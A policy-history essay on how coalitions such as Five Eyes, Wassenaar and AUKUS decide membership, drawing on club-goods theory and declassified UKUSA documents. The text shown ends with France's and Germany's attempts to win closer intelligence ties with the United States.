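# How technology-sharing coalitions choose their members: Five Eyes, export-control groups, AUKUS and the case of AI

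## Why coalitions limit their membership

A technology-sharing coalition is a group of states that give one another access to secrets, weapons technology or controlled goods on terms they do not offer to everyone. The five members of the Five Eyes, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, exchange intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, known as signals intelligence. The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 participants, which coordinate their controls on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. AUKUS is a 2021 agreement among three countries, under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Governments now face a similar choice over advanced AI. They must decide which allies to admit to a common effort on chips, models or research, which to give only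 partial access, and which to refuse.

History explains some of the difference in size between coalitions. Much of the rest depends on whether a coalition exists to share secrets, deny a technology to a rival, or produce something together.

James Buchanan and Mancur Olson supplied the basic economic theory in the 1960s. Buchanan asked how many people should share a good that gets crowded. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) illustrates his answer with a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the cost per head, but a pool of a given size has a best number of users. Olson asked when a group wants to grow at all. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that this depends on the group's objective, not on who its members are. Firms that are holding up a price want fewer rivals, but the same firms want as much support as they can get when they lobby for a tariff.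 By the same reasoning, one set of allies could sensibly want a very small group for codebreaking and a large one for export controls.

### Sharing secrets

*Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) drew on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts and found that states usually prefer to exchange intelligence in pairs, mainly for security. In larger groups, members tend to share only what they would trust the least trusted member to read, so they leave out detail and circulate broad reports. Admitting a less trusted state can therefore reduce what the existing members get from each other, even if the newcomer never leaks anything.

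Walsh's *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (2007) distinguishes between a government that deliberately passes shared material to a third state and one that unknowingly has a spy in its ranks. Suppliers can also cheat by inventing intelligence, withholding it or overstating how good their sources are. Leaks and cheating are hard to detect because services hide their sources even from allies, and hard to punish by public accusation because the accuser would have to reveal what it had shared.

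The risk of a leak can grow quickly with membership. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year, independently of the others. The group avoids a leak only if every member does, so the chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* members is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is about 10% with 5 members, 25% with 14 and 57% with 42.

The model leaves out a good deal, including differences between members. If one of the five has a 10% chance of a leak instead of 2%, the group's risk rises from 10% to 17%, about as much as adding four ordinary members would raise it. Members also hold different amounts of intelligence. Byman cites a 2017 report that the United States provided 90% of the intelligence shared with Australia in the Five Eyes, which suggests that a leak in Washington could expose far more than one in a smaller capital. All five states have had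 serious lapses, and some of the largest leaks, including Edward Snowden's in 2013, came from the United States.

The risks are not independent either. One hostile service may target every member at once, or a network they all use may have a flaw. If the risks were perfectly correlated, a group of 42 would have the same 2% chance of a bad year as a single state, though the bad year would be much worse. The early Cold War is a partial example. According to Walsh, American officials concluded that Soviet spies had penetrated the United States, Britain and Canada with roughly equal success. The exchange continued even after Soviet agents were discovered in Britain. Walsh's explanation is partly that Moscow might have been getting some of the same material from its agents in the United States anyway.

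Compartments restrict each file to those who need it, so a larger group does not necessarily mean a larger audience for each file. In the model, a file that goes to five of 42 members carries a 10% risk, compared with 57% if it goes to all of them. The model also leaves out what a new member contributes. Estonia is small, but Byman rates its intelligence service as superb and notes its many Russian speakers and long focus on Russia. Those strengths may justify an extra 2% risk.

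### Denying technology to a rival

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients, from trade sanctions, which are meant to change a particular target's behaviour. Supplier states coordinate their controls through four multilateral regimes. But when governments use export controls to keep a technology from one rival, success depends heavily on the suppliers that have not joined.

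Suppose a rival buys 100 chipmaking machines a year, 90 from firms in coalition states and 10 from a firm elsewhere. If the coalition stops selling, the rival gets only 10 machines in the first year. If the outside firm can double its output annually, it delivers 20 in the second year, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth, and can supply all 100 in the fifth. If it can grow by only 25% a year, reaching 100 takes more than ten years. Meanwhile, the coalition's firms lose 90 sales a year, and the outside firm gains revenue that it can spend on developing better machines. The rival could recover faster if the outside firm has customers in other countries, because the firm can divert their machines to the rival at once and leave those customers to buy from the coalition.

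When a supplier outside the coalition sells what the members refuse to sell, the sales are called backfill. Olson had described the same mechanism in price cartels. A single firm that stays out can keep expanding at the cartel's expense until it has taken the entire gain, unless its costs rise steeply with output. A cartel therefore wants as few firms in the industry as possible, but it often needs all the remaining firms to join. A coalition that denies technology is in much the same position. A 90% share of supply may be ample for a machine that takes a decade to learn to build, but it is nearly useless for a part that any competent workshop can copy.

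The target of a denial coalition can still buy from the coalition's own allies if they have agreed to control less than its leader does. This has happened with chipmaking equipment. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes toolmakers from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Israel and South Korea winning Chinese customers as American controls held back their US competitors. A person quoted in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* (2026) said that Chinese toolmakers under US restrictions cannot get American parts, but that Europe and Japan can supply substitutes for many of them. Most of these suppliers are in states friendly to Washington.

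An export-control group should include every important supplier and any state through which goods could easily be rerouted. Other states add little except another party to the negotiations.

### Producing something together

Joint production requires states that can contribute money, skills, sites or components, and that the others can trust with the work. Walsh's account of specialisation in intelligence also applies here. Partners gain most when each concentrates on a different part of the task instead of duplicating the others' work, but specialisation also increases the damage if one of them defects. If one state provides satellite images of a target country and another runs agents inside its government, either can leave the other with only part of the intelligence by withdrawing.

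Coalition members need to trust each other's companies as well as their governments, since companies do much of the work. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes the 1961 General Security Agreement between the United States and Britain, which has an annex on industry. Firms that a third country owns, controls or influences are ineligible for classified contracts, although the government releasing the information can consider exceptions case by case. Partners may therefore be unable to use a good ally's industrial base if too many of its firms are under foreign control or influence.

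The difficulty of sharing costs is another reason to limit membership. Olson showed that when members of a small group cannot keep one another from enjoying a common good, the largest member pays a disproportionate share and the group still produces too little. A smaller member that already receives more of the good than it would have bought has no reason to pay for more. A joint project can avoid some of this problem by withholding the product from states that do not contribute, which is a reason to admit states for particular work and not simply because they are friendly.

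In practice coalitions mix these purposes, even though they call for different numbers of members. To agree on what to deny a rival, governments must share some of what they know about the rival's capabilities and how they know it. But a supplier that is too important to leave out may not protect secrets well enough to be fully briefed. Much of these coalitions' structure and procedure exists to manage this problem.

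### Controlling access and admission

Originator control, also known as the third-party rule, lets a state share information while keeping its say over who else sees it. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a study of the law on intelligence oversight, calls it the dominant principle of international cooperation between services. Under the 1961 agreement, the recipient may not release information to a third government without the supplier's approval, must give it substantially the same protection as the supplier does, and may use it only for the purpose for which it was given. Some governments count their own oversight bodies as third parties, a practice Privacy International continues to criticize. The rule also prevents a member from giving an outside state access to other members' information on its own. Even a new member has no automatic right to older material if the states that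 supplied it object.

Under a consensus rule, one member can block any decision, including an admission, much as originator control lets the member that supplied a document block its further sharing. Davis (2025) reports in *Who Joins the Club* that international organisations often write vague entry criteria and then vote on each candidate, typically requiring unanimity or a supermajority. The Wassenaar Arrangement admits members by consensus. Olson's analysis of holdouts suggests that when a decision needs everyone's agreement, any single member can demand a large part of the gain in return for agreeing. Each new member also gets a veto over later admissions.

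Licence exemptions work differently, since one government can grant them alone. An exemption lets named countries or firms receive controlled items without case-by-case permission. In 2011 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls on dual-use goods, created one called Strategic Trade Authorization. BIS's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011) intended it for destinations that posed "relatively low risk" of misuse. The current rule, eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)*, divides eligible countries into two tiers. The upper tier, Country Group A:5, can receive many items controlled for any of six reasons, from national security to crime control. The lower tier, A:6, can receive only less sensitive items controlled for national security alone. Private recipients in both tiers must promise in writing to supply records to the US government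 and not to pass the goods to prohibited users.

Access can also vary within a single country. In 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates into the upper group, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the exemption there covers only approved entities on a separate list. Most of the country's firms therefore do not qualify for it.

A state can also earn an exemption by matching the exporter's rules. In September 2024 BIS introduced one for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on certain semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items. Countries qualify separately for each item. The December 2024 version of BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists 14 foreign countries for quantum computers but only five for a category of 3D-printing equipment. An alliance with the United States did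 not substitute for matching rules. South Korea, a treaty ally and a leading chipmaker, was absent from the first list, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), and was still absent in December.

These exemptions are one kind of outer circle, a status short of membership that still brings some access. In signals intelligence, the outer circle is usually made up of third parties, states outside the five core partners that exchange some material under separate, narrower agreements. An export-control group may have voluntary adherents, which follow its lists but have no vote, and some bodies allow observers, which attend meetings but take no part in decisions. A weapons programme may take on a partner for a single project.

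A coalition's outer circle can be tightly controlled. Walsh's main example is West Germany after the Second World War, where the United States wanted intelligence on Soviet forces. The Gehlen Organization could collect it, but the Americans distrusted the service, some of whose staff had worked for the Nazi regime. Washington entered an unequal partnership with it, paying much of its budget, setting its priorities, and requiring accounts and the names and past activities of its staff. Britain, which the Americans trusted more, accepted much lighter supervision. A stronger state may therefore give access to a weaker one it distrusts, but on stricter terms, provided that it is willing to pay for oversight and the weaker state is willing to accept it.

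### Four questions for each case

Four questions help to compare coalitions as different as a codebreaking pact and an export-control list: who decided on membership, what test they used, what outsiders got, and what harm exclusion or delay caused.

Every member, a dominant state or a single agency may decide who joins, and the formal rule does not always settle which. The published criteria may also differ from the ones applied. Davis and Pratt (2021), in *The Forces of Attraction*, found that states admit or exclude others from economic organisations according to how similar their foreign policies are. Davis's wider analysis of more than 200 such bodies found that alliances, similar voting at the United Nations and trade ties raise the chance of membership. In an interview with Genieser, in *Members Only*, Davis likened these organisations to golf clubs, which have hidden rules and sponsors,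 rather than soccer teams, which select on performance. This evidence concerns economic bodies, and secrecy or weapons work may impose stricter practical tests, but it is still a reason to compare any stated criterion with the states that were actually admitted.

Coalitions have given outsiders anything from nothing to nearly every benefit of membership except a vote. These benefits affect how much exclusion harms the coalition, because a state with a good exemption or a useful intelligence exchange has less reason to build a rival capability or to sell to the coalition's target.

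Cost is the hardest of the four to measure, and it arises whether members admit a candidate or wait. Davis finds that exit and expulsion are rare, so a mistaken admission tends to last, whereas members can reverse a refusal later. That favours caution, but a candidate may have more to give up if it joins later. In the machine example, the outside supplier would have given up 10 sales a year by joining at the start. By the fourth year it would be giving up 80, and could be expected to ask for correspondingly more in return.

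## How the UKUSA agreement came to have five members

Britain and the United States decided the membership of the Five Eyes between themselves. They were the only parties to the agreement of 5 March 1946, on which the group is still based, and to a revised draft from 1956. Canada, Australia and New Zealand gained their places through clauses on the British Commonwealth and through an appendix that recognised them by name.

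### From wartime exchange to peacetime agreement

The agreement grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War. The Black Vault's *UKUSA Agreement 1940-1956*, a collection of the declassified papers, lists two agreements from June 1943. That year Britain's Government Code and Cypher School took the main responsibility for German and Italian military codes, and the US Army for Japanese ones. According to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the US Army and Navy each developed their own wartime ties with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. (NSA, the National Security Agency, is the American signals intelligence agency.)

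In October 1945 Sir Edward Travis, the head of Britain's Government Code and Cypher School, went to Washington to propose a full peacetime partnership. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (1945), which ran the American side, recorded his case in its minutes of 15 October. He wanted each side to have full access to the other's work, because he thought the branches of signals intelligence overlapped too much for partial cooperation to succeed. Under his proposal, either side could leave when the arrangement stopped being useful.

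The Americans were more cautious. At a later meeting, on 1 November, the chairman, Rear Admiral Joseph Redman, doubted that Britain could expect complete exchange in every kind of work (Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board, 1945). The two sides compromised by separating products, such as intercepted messages and translations, from the methods used to obtain them. A party could hold back a product only if the other agreed, but it could hold back a method by giving notice, provided it described the method well enough to convey its importance. One American general wanted notice to be enough for products too, since agreement might not always be possible. The others kept the stricter rule because it would force the two sides to settle their differences.

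These terms became paragraphs 4 and 5 of the 1956 draft. The appendices of early 1946, which include NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), gave more practical detail. They required each side to routinely send the other copies of all its raw intercepts, without waiting for a request. Because sharing everything was the default, admitting another country was a much larger step than it would have been under an agreement to trade reports one at a time.

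### Neither parties nor third parties

Paragraph 6 of the 1956 draft set the rules for dealing with third parties and closely followed the 1945 text. Neither side could deal with a third party on communications intelligence without the other's consent. Once it had consent, it could act as it thought best and did not have to disclose its channels, but it had to share the results. The 1945 draft forbade both sides to reveal the agreement to any third party, while the 1956 draft allowed this if both consented. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* notes that Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the successor to the British school, did not officially acknowledge the agreement until 2006.

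The Dominions, as Britain called the self-governing countries of its empire, needed separate treatment. Travis told the Americans in October 1945 that the agreement must cover Canada to some extent and should probably cover Australia. He said that leaving Canada out would embarrass everyone concerned. Those present agreed to bring the Dominions within the agreement's scope, "with proper control".

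The choice on 1 November was between looser and tighter British control over American dealings with the Dominions. Commodore Thomas Inglis preferred the looser version, under which American agencies could deal with any Dominion after hearing London's views. US Army intelligence wanted London to act as broker for the Dominions, and Redman, citing wartime experience, also favoured tighter control. The British wanted a preferred position, but F. H. Hinsley, one of their negotiators, conceded that London could not claim complete authority over the Dominions' agencies or act alone on Canada's behalf.

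The negotiators therefore chose the stricter version, with an exception for Canada. The draft they approved, the Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), required the Americans to get London's approval for arrangements with any other Dominion. They could open talks with Canada freely and only had to obtain London's views before completing an arrangement. Either side could send intelligence to Ottawa, although Brigadier General W. Preston Corderman warned that this would let Canada play the two off against each other. Redman expected a three-way exchange. Canada was already part of the working arrangements, as the 1946 appendices provided for a radio circuit between London and Oshawa, Ontario, and an American landline from there to Washington.

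The same meeting redefined a third party as any person or authority outside the United States, the British Empire and the Dominions. The Dominions were not parties to the agreement, but they were no longer third parties either. NSA now calls Canada, Australia and New Zealand "second parties". Under the agreement, Washington and London both had to agree before either approached a third party, but London could make arrangements with a Dominion as long as it kept Washington informed.

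### How Australia lost access and regained it

The United States could withhold secrets from a Dominion despite its privileged status. In 1947 and 1948, American codebreakers working on Soviet cables in the programme later called Venona found that the Soviet embassy in Canberra had obtained classified documents, including British strategic planning papers. The evidence pointed to a leak in Australia's Department of External Affairs. In 1948 the United States stopped sending Australia classified information.

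The evidence was hard to use because of its source. When the head of MI5, Britain's security service, went to Australia early that year, he could not explain how London knew of the leaks, and began with a cover story about a defector. Walsh describes this problem, in which an ally cannot prove a breach without revealing a secret of its own. One reason Britain wanted the matter settled was that it was developing guided missiles with Australia at the Woomera range and hoped for American help with the work.

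Ben Chifley's Labor government founded the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) in March 1949, with advice from MI5. The new service gave Washington and London an Australian body that could vet officials and pursue the suspected spies. Australia regained access in stages. ASIO probably deserves much of the credit, but Robert Menzies, a conservative and strong anti-communist, had also replaced Chifley in December 1949, and Australian troops had joined the American-led war in Korea in 1950.

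The United States treated Australia more harshly than it treated Britain. It kept exchanging intelligence with Britain even after Soviet agents were discovered there. The Americans had less to lose from a break with Australia, since Britain supplied them with far more. They could also restrict what Australia received through Britain. Under a US–British policy on military information from August 1948, which the State Department has published, Britain was to seek American consent before releasing information of American or joint origin to third nations. The Dominions and India counted as nations separate from the United Kingdom under this policy.

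### The revision of 1955–56

By the mid-1950s Australia had rejoined the exchange and had a written place in it. American, British and Australian officials had worked out terms at a conference in Melbourne in September 1953. The US Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), which had taken over the American side, ratified the results and asked for an appendix setting out the relationship. USCIB's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) contains the draft that its counterpart, the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB), sent to Washington in April 1955.

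The new Appendix J recognised only Canada, Australia and New Zealand as "UKUSA-collaborating" countries. Its full text and the revised agreement are in a declassified file from 1955–56, which opens with a note by LSIB (1955). The revision is a working draft. According to a covering note from October 1956, representatives of NSA and GCHQ had agreed it informally, but the two boards had not yet formally approved it. The draft is good evidence of what the two agencies wanted, though not of the final wording. The agencies had chosen to amend the 1946 agreement as little as possible instead of negotiating a new one, and Appendix J repeated the 1946 clauses on the Commonwealth.

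Together, the draft and the appendix created four grades of outsider:

| Country | What Washington needed before making arrangements | What London needed before making arrangements | Who approved sending it intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | London's views | Nothing, but it had to inform Washington | Either board |
| Australia and New Zealand | London's approval | Nothing, but it had to inform Washington | London |
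| Rest of the Commonwealth | London's approval | Washington's views | London |
| Third parties | London's agreement, except where Appendix P allowed otherwise | Washington's agreement, with the same exception | Both boards jointly |

In return, the three collaborating countries gave formal assurances that they would follow the rules on third parties, security and keeping intelligence away from anyone who would exploit it commercially. Britain also required their "unequivocal acceptance" of its regulations for handling signals intelligence, and made its continued cooperation conditional on their compliance. Neither board could normally give them material from the other's agencies without consent. The directors of NSA and GCHQ decided which technical material was relevant to the three countries' work.

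Australia and New Zealand had little say over these terms. The British letter of April 1955 suggested that certain partner authorities should subscribe only to an annex, J1, and be told what Appendix J contained. The censor removed the authorities' names, but the annex concerned these two countries. If membership includes a say over who else joins, neither was yet a full member.

The annex also shows that Canada had a purely national agency in Ottawa, while Australia's Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with a mixed staff. GCHQ controlled the Branch's technical work. NSA would work directly with Melbourne, but on tasks that NSA had judged suitable, and GCHQ would give the Americans advance notice of any new ones. This arrangement let New Zealand contribute people to a shared agency without first building a large one at home. British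 control in Melbourne presumably reassured Washington, which had cut Australia off only a few years earlier.

### India, Pakistan and South Africa

The definition of third parties left out the whole Commonwealth, which seems odd if only three countries were to collaborate. Its timing mostly explains this. In 1945 London still ruled India, and the draft agreement defined the British Empire as all British territory outside the Dominions. India therefore fell under the London board's authority, much as Kenya or Malaya did. South Africa was already a Dominion. India and Pakistan became Dominions at independence in 1947 and stayed in the Commonwealth after becoming republics, so the exemption carried over to them.

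By 1956 the category "British Commonwealth" was open-ended, because any colony that gained independence and joined the Commonwealth would not count as a third party. NSA and GCHQ had not agreed on what the term meant. Their draft left its definition blank, with a note that the Americans wanted London to write it. Appendix J ensured that no country was admitted because of this loose wording.

In practice India, Pakistan and South Africa got no right to any intelligence. The United States could not approach them without Britain's approval, and Britain could not start or pursue arrangements with them until it had heard the American view. Their one formal advantage over a third party such as France was that the United States could not block their arrangements with Britain, whereas it could block a British arrangement with France, subject to the exceptions in Appendix P.

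The agreement obliged each side to share what it learned from foreign communications, but it defined a foreign country as any country outside the United States and the Commonwealth. Read literally, the released text did not require Britain or the United States to share anything it intercepted from the Indian government. This would have suited London, since in October 1945 Travis had wanted to leave room for exceptions on purely British matters, like those the Americans might want for the Philippines.

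South Africa left the Commonwealth in May 1961. NSA lists a February 1961 version of Appendix J, which still covered Commonwealth countries other than the United Kingdom. Unless the definition of a third party had changed by May, South Africa became one when it left, without any decision about its intelligence service.

### Appendix P and the limits on third parties

Appendix P set out what each side could do with third parties without asking the other. The 1955–56 file lists it by title but does not include its text. In USCIB's *Appendix "P" to the UK/USA Agreement* (1955), the director of GCHQ recalled discovering in 1954 that the American and British agencies had read one paragraph differently. The Americans had read an "or" literally, while the British had read it as "and". The directors settled the matter by letter in the summer of 1955 and saw no need for an amendment.

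Some disputes were harder to settle. According to minutes of USCIB (1955), the American board opposed British recommendations that May. NSA's director, General Ralph Canine, suggested reminding London of the agreement's "moral, if not legal" ban on acting alone, but his colleagues declined. Canine's phrase suggests he thought the rule depended on goodwill as much as on its wording. This is plausible, since either side could end the agreement at any time by giving notice.

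The limits could also change. One American paper, declassified by NSA, proposed arrangements with several third-party governments that would probably go beyond Appendix P but remain narrower than the exchange with Britain. The group of third-party partners could therefore grow without adding core members, and it did in later decades.

### When Canada joined

NSA and GCHQ published many of these papers in 2010. NSA's announcement, *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), says that Britain and the United States extended the agreement to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956. Histories often give 1949 for Canada instead, the year of CANUSA, a separate agreement between Washington and Ottawa. One could also argue for 1946, since Canada had a special position in the original agreement.

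Canada collaborated from the start, and its formal terms with the United States followed in the late 1940s. NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British Comint Agreement* shows that the 1948 appendices, like those of 1946, were between the American and London boards alone, so Canada did not become a third signatory that year. Its bilateral relationship with Washington appears separately in NSA's *Principles of Security and Dissemination* (1953), a security appendix between USCIB, the American board, and CRC, probably Canada's Communications Research Committee. In March 1953, British and American delegates left a question about intelligence in NATO's Atlantic command for further talks with Canada, according to a conference report released by NSA (1953).

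Australia and New Zealand have no single date of entry either. One could date their entry to the Melbourne conference of 1953 or the appendix of 1955 as reasonably as to 1956.

### Why these five

NSA itself favours wartime habit as the explanation, and the three Dominions in its account of the war are the same three that Appendix J recognised. Wartime cooperation left the partners with trained staff, stations and personal contacts to build on, but they still did not trust one another fully. Redman drew on wartime experience to argue for more control over the Dominions' agencies, and Australia's service in the war did not protect it in 1948.

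Having good sites for listening stations was not enough to secure membership. In October 1945 Major General Clayton Bissell asked Travis whether colonies that hosted intercept stations would receive intelligence in return. Travis said they would receive only urgent tactical material, for local commanders under British control, and Bissell approved. Unlike a colony, Canada or Australia could refuse the use of its territory. Yet sovereignty and a useful site did not secure membership for Pakistan, which joined two Western alliances in the mid-1950s and hosted an American listening station near Peshawar from 1959.

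Imperial ties do more to explain the group's membership. Britain wanted to keep its preferred position in the Dominions, and the Americans accepted this because it gave them fewer organisations to deal with and tighter security. Without the link to London, Australia and New Zealand would have started as third parties, however useful they were. But India, Pakistan and South Africa had the same link, so imperial ties cannot explain why only some Commonwealth countries became members.

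A common language was useful because, under the 1946 appendices, the two sides exchanged decrypted messages in English translation and agreed on standard translations of difficult foreign terms. But Indian, Pakistani and South African officials also worked in English. The role of cultural affinity is harder to judge. The three chosen countries had populations mainly of European descent and close ties to Britain, and officials who shared a prejudice in their favour would have had no reason to write it down. South Africa is a partial counterexample, since it had a white government but was not chosen.

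The most convincing explanation is that Britain and the United States chose the Commonwealth countries that already had working arrangements with London and would accept its security rules. The security condition is explicit in the documents, and Australia's suspension shows that Washington would act on its own doubts. The documents give much less information about why India and South Africa were never asked to accept the same rules. India's refusal to take sides in the Cold War would have been reason enough for Washington, but that does not explain the exclusion of South Africa, whose government was firmly anti-communist.

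## The outer circles of Five Eyes and the states that sought more

Most states that exchange signals intelligence with the United States do so as third parties. NSA's *Approved SIGINT Partners*, a slide from about 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked, lists 33 of them, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and Pakistan. The UKUSA text had once exempted India and Pakistan from third-party status because they were members of the Commonwealth.

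Meals (2003) told NSA's staff in *Chef's Choice* that the agency shares information across the board with the other four Five Eyes members but tailors its exchange with third parties to each country. France, Germany and Japan have all sought something better, though not all the same thing.

### What third parties give and get

NSA dates Appendix P, the part of the agreement on third parties, to February 1952. A year later, American and British officials added two annexes on sharing with NATO allies (NSA, *Final Report*, 1953). The annexes covered "Y", the intelligence that field units could quickly extract from enemy radio traffic for the commanders they supported. In a war, several allies would run such units side by side and would need to exchange at least some of their results.

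Under these rules, third parties would normally receive the output of American and British field units automatically once a war had begun. Both governments had to approve the release of any material from their national agencies, and it had to be something that a field unit could have produced itself and that would greatly improve the unit's work. They withheld almost everything else. Third parties had to accept minimum security rules and were not to learn that Britain and the United States worked together on anything beyond Y. Within those limits, the annexes called for "wholehearted" cooperation.

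Access also depended on what a country contributed. In the Atlantic command, a country that only used shore stations to help locate transmitters would not necessarily receive other kinds of Y. Canadian, American and British authorities jointly decided what the Atlantic allies could have.

By 1954 some third parties were unhappy with their terms, and NSA and the CIA disagreed about what to do. USCIB (1954) circulated papers from both agencies, in which the countries' names are now redacted. NSA described past American policy as getting "as much as possible for as little as possible", usually by paying in cash and equipment. It thought this approach would eventually fail with the more capable services, which would want intelligence in return once they had enough equipment.

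NSA therefore proposed exchanging material with selected countries up to the level of skill they had already shown. If a partner had broken a major Soviet military code, NSA would give it whatever complementary material it had on that code. It would not help with a second Soviet code that the partner had shown no ability to break. As NSA pointed out, a secret that another country can discover on its own is not much of a secret, so this rule gives away little.

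The CIA preferred to keep compensating foreign services mainly with cash, equipment and other kinds of information, and to handle most contacts itself so that they would not deal with NSA directly. It also argued that informal arrangements were easier to end if a partner's security proved poor.

Later practice looks more like NSA's proposal. In NSA's *What Are We After with Our Third Party Relationships* (2009), an official explained that partners usually want American technology and global reach. They offer language skills, regional knowledge and access to communications that NSA cannot easily obtain. After decades of cooperation, NSA might share an advanced technique with a proven partner that was willing to do something politically risky in return. The official also thought these relationships survived most political quarrels, partly because few senior people in partner governments knew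 about them.

NSA's internal papers on individual partners, most of them from April 2013, show how much the terms of cooperation varied. Sweden supplied intelligence on Russia that NSA could not get elsewhere, and NSA ran Swedish search terms at some of its own collection sites. Saudi Arabia provided no finished reports but gave NSA access to communications around the Gulf, and it received help with decryption. A direction-finding site in Turkey contributed to about 400,000 position fixes a year for the Five Eyes, while Turkey received about 5,000 from the wider network. Some third parties went further and let NSA install equipment on fibre-optic cables, according to The Intercept (2014).

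A third party can therefore be more useful than a member. New Zealand's contribution, as described in the same papers, included coverage of the South Pacific and some Asian diplomatic traffic. It was valuable, but hardly more so than Sweden's work on Russia. Yet New Zealand was part of a highly integrated system and received raw traffic as well as finished reports, while Sweden had to negotiate for what it got.

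The other difference is protection from espionage. NSA spies on many of its third parties, and they spy on it and on each other. The five members have an understanding that they will not spy on one another, though a leaked NSA draft directive from 2005 reserved each government's right to act against the other's citizens when its national interest required it.

### Nine Eyes and Fourteen Eyes

The Nine Eyes and Fourteen Eyes were forums for particular kinds of work, and the countries that joined the Five Eyes in them remained third parties to the UKUSA agreement. Popular accounts often mistakenly describe the three groups as concentric rings, each a wider and weaker version of that agreement.

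The evidence is best for the Fourteen Eyes, whose real name is SIGINT Seniors Europe. A short extract from a leaked NSA (2013) document lists its members as the Five Eyes plus Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, and calls these nine third parties. The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018) traces the group to 1982, when it had nine members and concentrated on the Soviet military. After the September 2001 attacks, it grew to 14 and shifted its focus to terrorism. The NSA leads both this group and a smaller Pacific counterpart.

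The press first used the name "Nine Eyes" in November 2013, for the Five Eyes plus Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Documents published in 2019 indicate that this group was the Afghanistan SIGINT Coalition, which began in 2009 with nine members. It collected data from mobile phones in Afghanistan and fed it into an NSA system that supported military operations. By January 2013, before the press reported the name, the coalition had grown to the same 14 members as SIGINT Seniors Europe.

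Reports of "Five Eyes plus" groups are harder to check. Lux Ex Umbra's *Five Eyes SIGINT governance* (2018) cites a newspaper report, sourced to a French official, that a "Five Eyes plus France" group met in Washington at least once a year. Other reports describe exchanges with Germany and Japan about China and Russia, and with France, Japan and South Korea about North Korea.

| Group | Members besides the Five Eyes | Main work | Evidence for the membership |
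|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Eyes | Denmark, France, Netherlands, Norway | Phone data in Afghanistan | Press reports for the four names; leaked documents for the coalition |
| Fourteen Eyes | The same four, plus Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden | Soviet forces, later terrorism | Leaked NSA document |
| "Five Eyes plus" groups | Some of France, Germany, Japan and South Korea | China, Russia, North Korea | Press reports |

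Each group brought in the countries that were useful for its task. Norway and Denmark had troops in Afghanistan, so it was worth giving them the phone data that other allies collected there. Having troops there did not entitle them to American intelligence on Latin America or protect their own governments from NSA surveillance.

### France's attempt to become a sixth member

France came closer to joining Five Eyes than any other outsider, if the press reports are right. According to the French magazine L'Obs, the United States suggested in 2009 that France become the sixth member. President Nicolas Sarkozy asked for the same status as the other members, including an agreement that the two countries would not spy on each other. The NSA's director approved, but the CIA's director and President Barack Obama did not, and France then turned down the reduced offer.

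No published document confirms this account. American newspapers reported in 2010 that Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, had been pressing for an agreement with France against the White House's wishes. They described a bilateral ban on spying, which is less than membership of the Five Eyes. Blair may have hoped that the ban would lead to membership.

Obama himself said in February 2014, at a press conference with Sarkozy's successor, François Hollande, that the United States had no "no-spy agreement" with any country, including Britain. If so, Sarkozy had asked for a written guarantee that even the existing members lacked. They relied on habit and on an understanding built up over more than 60 years, which France could not acquire by signing a treaty.

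France got much of the practical benefit anyway. Its foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, began talks with NSA on closer cooperation in late 2006. NSA's 2009 interview mentions an unnamed European partner that, hoping for closer collaboration, had become much more open about its methods since electing a pro-American president. The description fits France under Sarkozy, who took office in 2007, but it could also fit another country.

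The DGSE and the NSA reportedly signed a memorandum on exchanging data in 2011 or soon after. German and French newspapers, citing Snowden's documents, also reported an exchange agreement, codenamed Lustre, between France and the Five Eyes. In October 2013 Le Monde published figures showing that the NSA had obtained records of about 70 million French communications in a month, and presented them as evidence of American spying on France. American officials replied that European services had collected such data themselves and handed them over. Later French reporting largely accepted this explanation.

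### Germany's request for a no-spy agreement

Germany wanted protection from American spying more than membership in Five Eyes. Snowden's disclosures in the summer of 2013 caused an uproar there, and Chancellor Angela Merkel faced an election in September. In August her chief of staff, Ronald Pofalla, announced that the United States had offered to negotiate a no-spy agreement. The German government wanted a commitment that neither country would spy on the other, conduct economic espionage, violate the other's laws or harm its national interests. In October it emerged that the NSA had apparently monitored Merkel's mobile phone, which made an agreement far more important to the German government.

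Two members of the US House of Representatives, Democrat Tim Ryan and Republican Charles Dent, urged the administration to bring Germany into the Five Eyes.

The negotiations failed in early 2014. American officials told German officials that they had no such agreement with their closest allies and that one with Germany would set a precedent. The objection was serious because all the other third parties could have asked for the same. The United States also had its own reasons to collect intelligence in Germany, where some of the September 2001 hijackers had lived. Emails that German media published in 2015 suggest that Washington had never promised Berlin what Pofalla announced.

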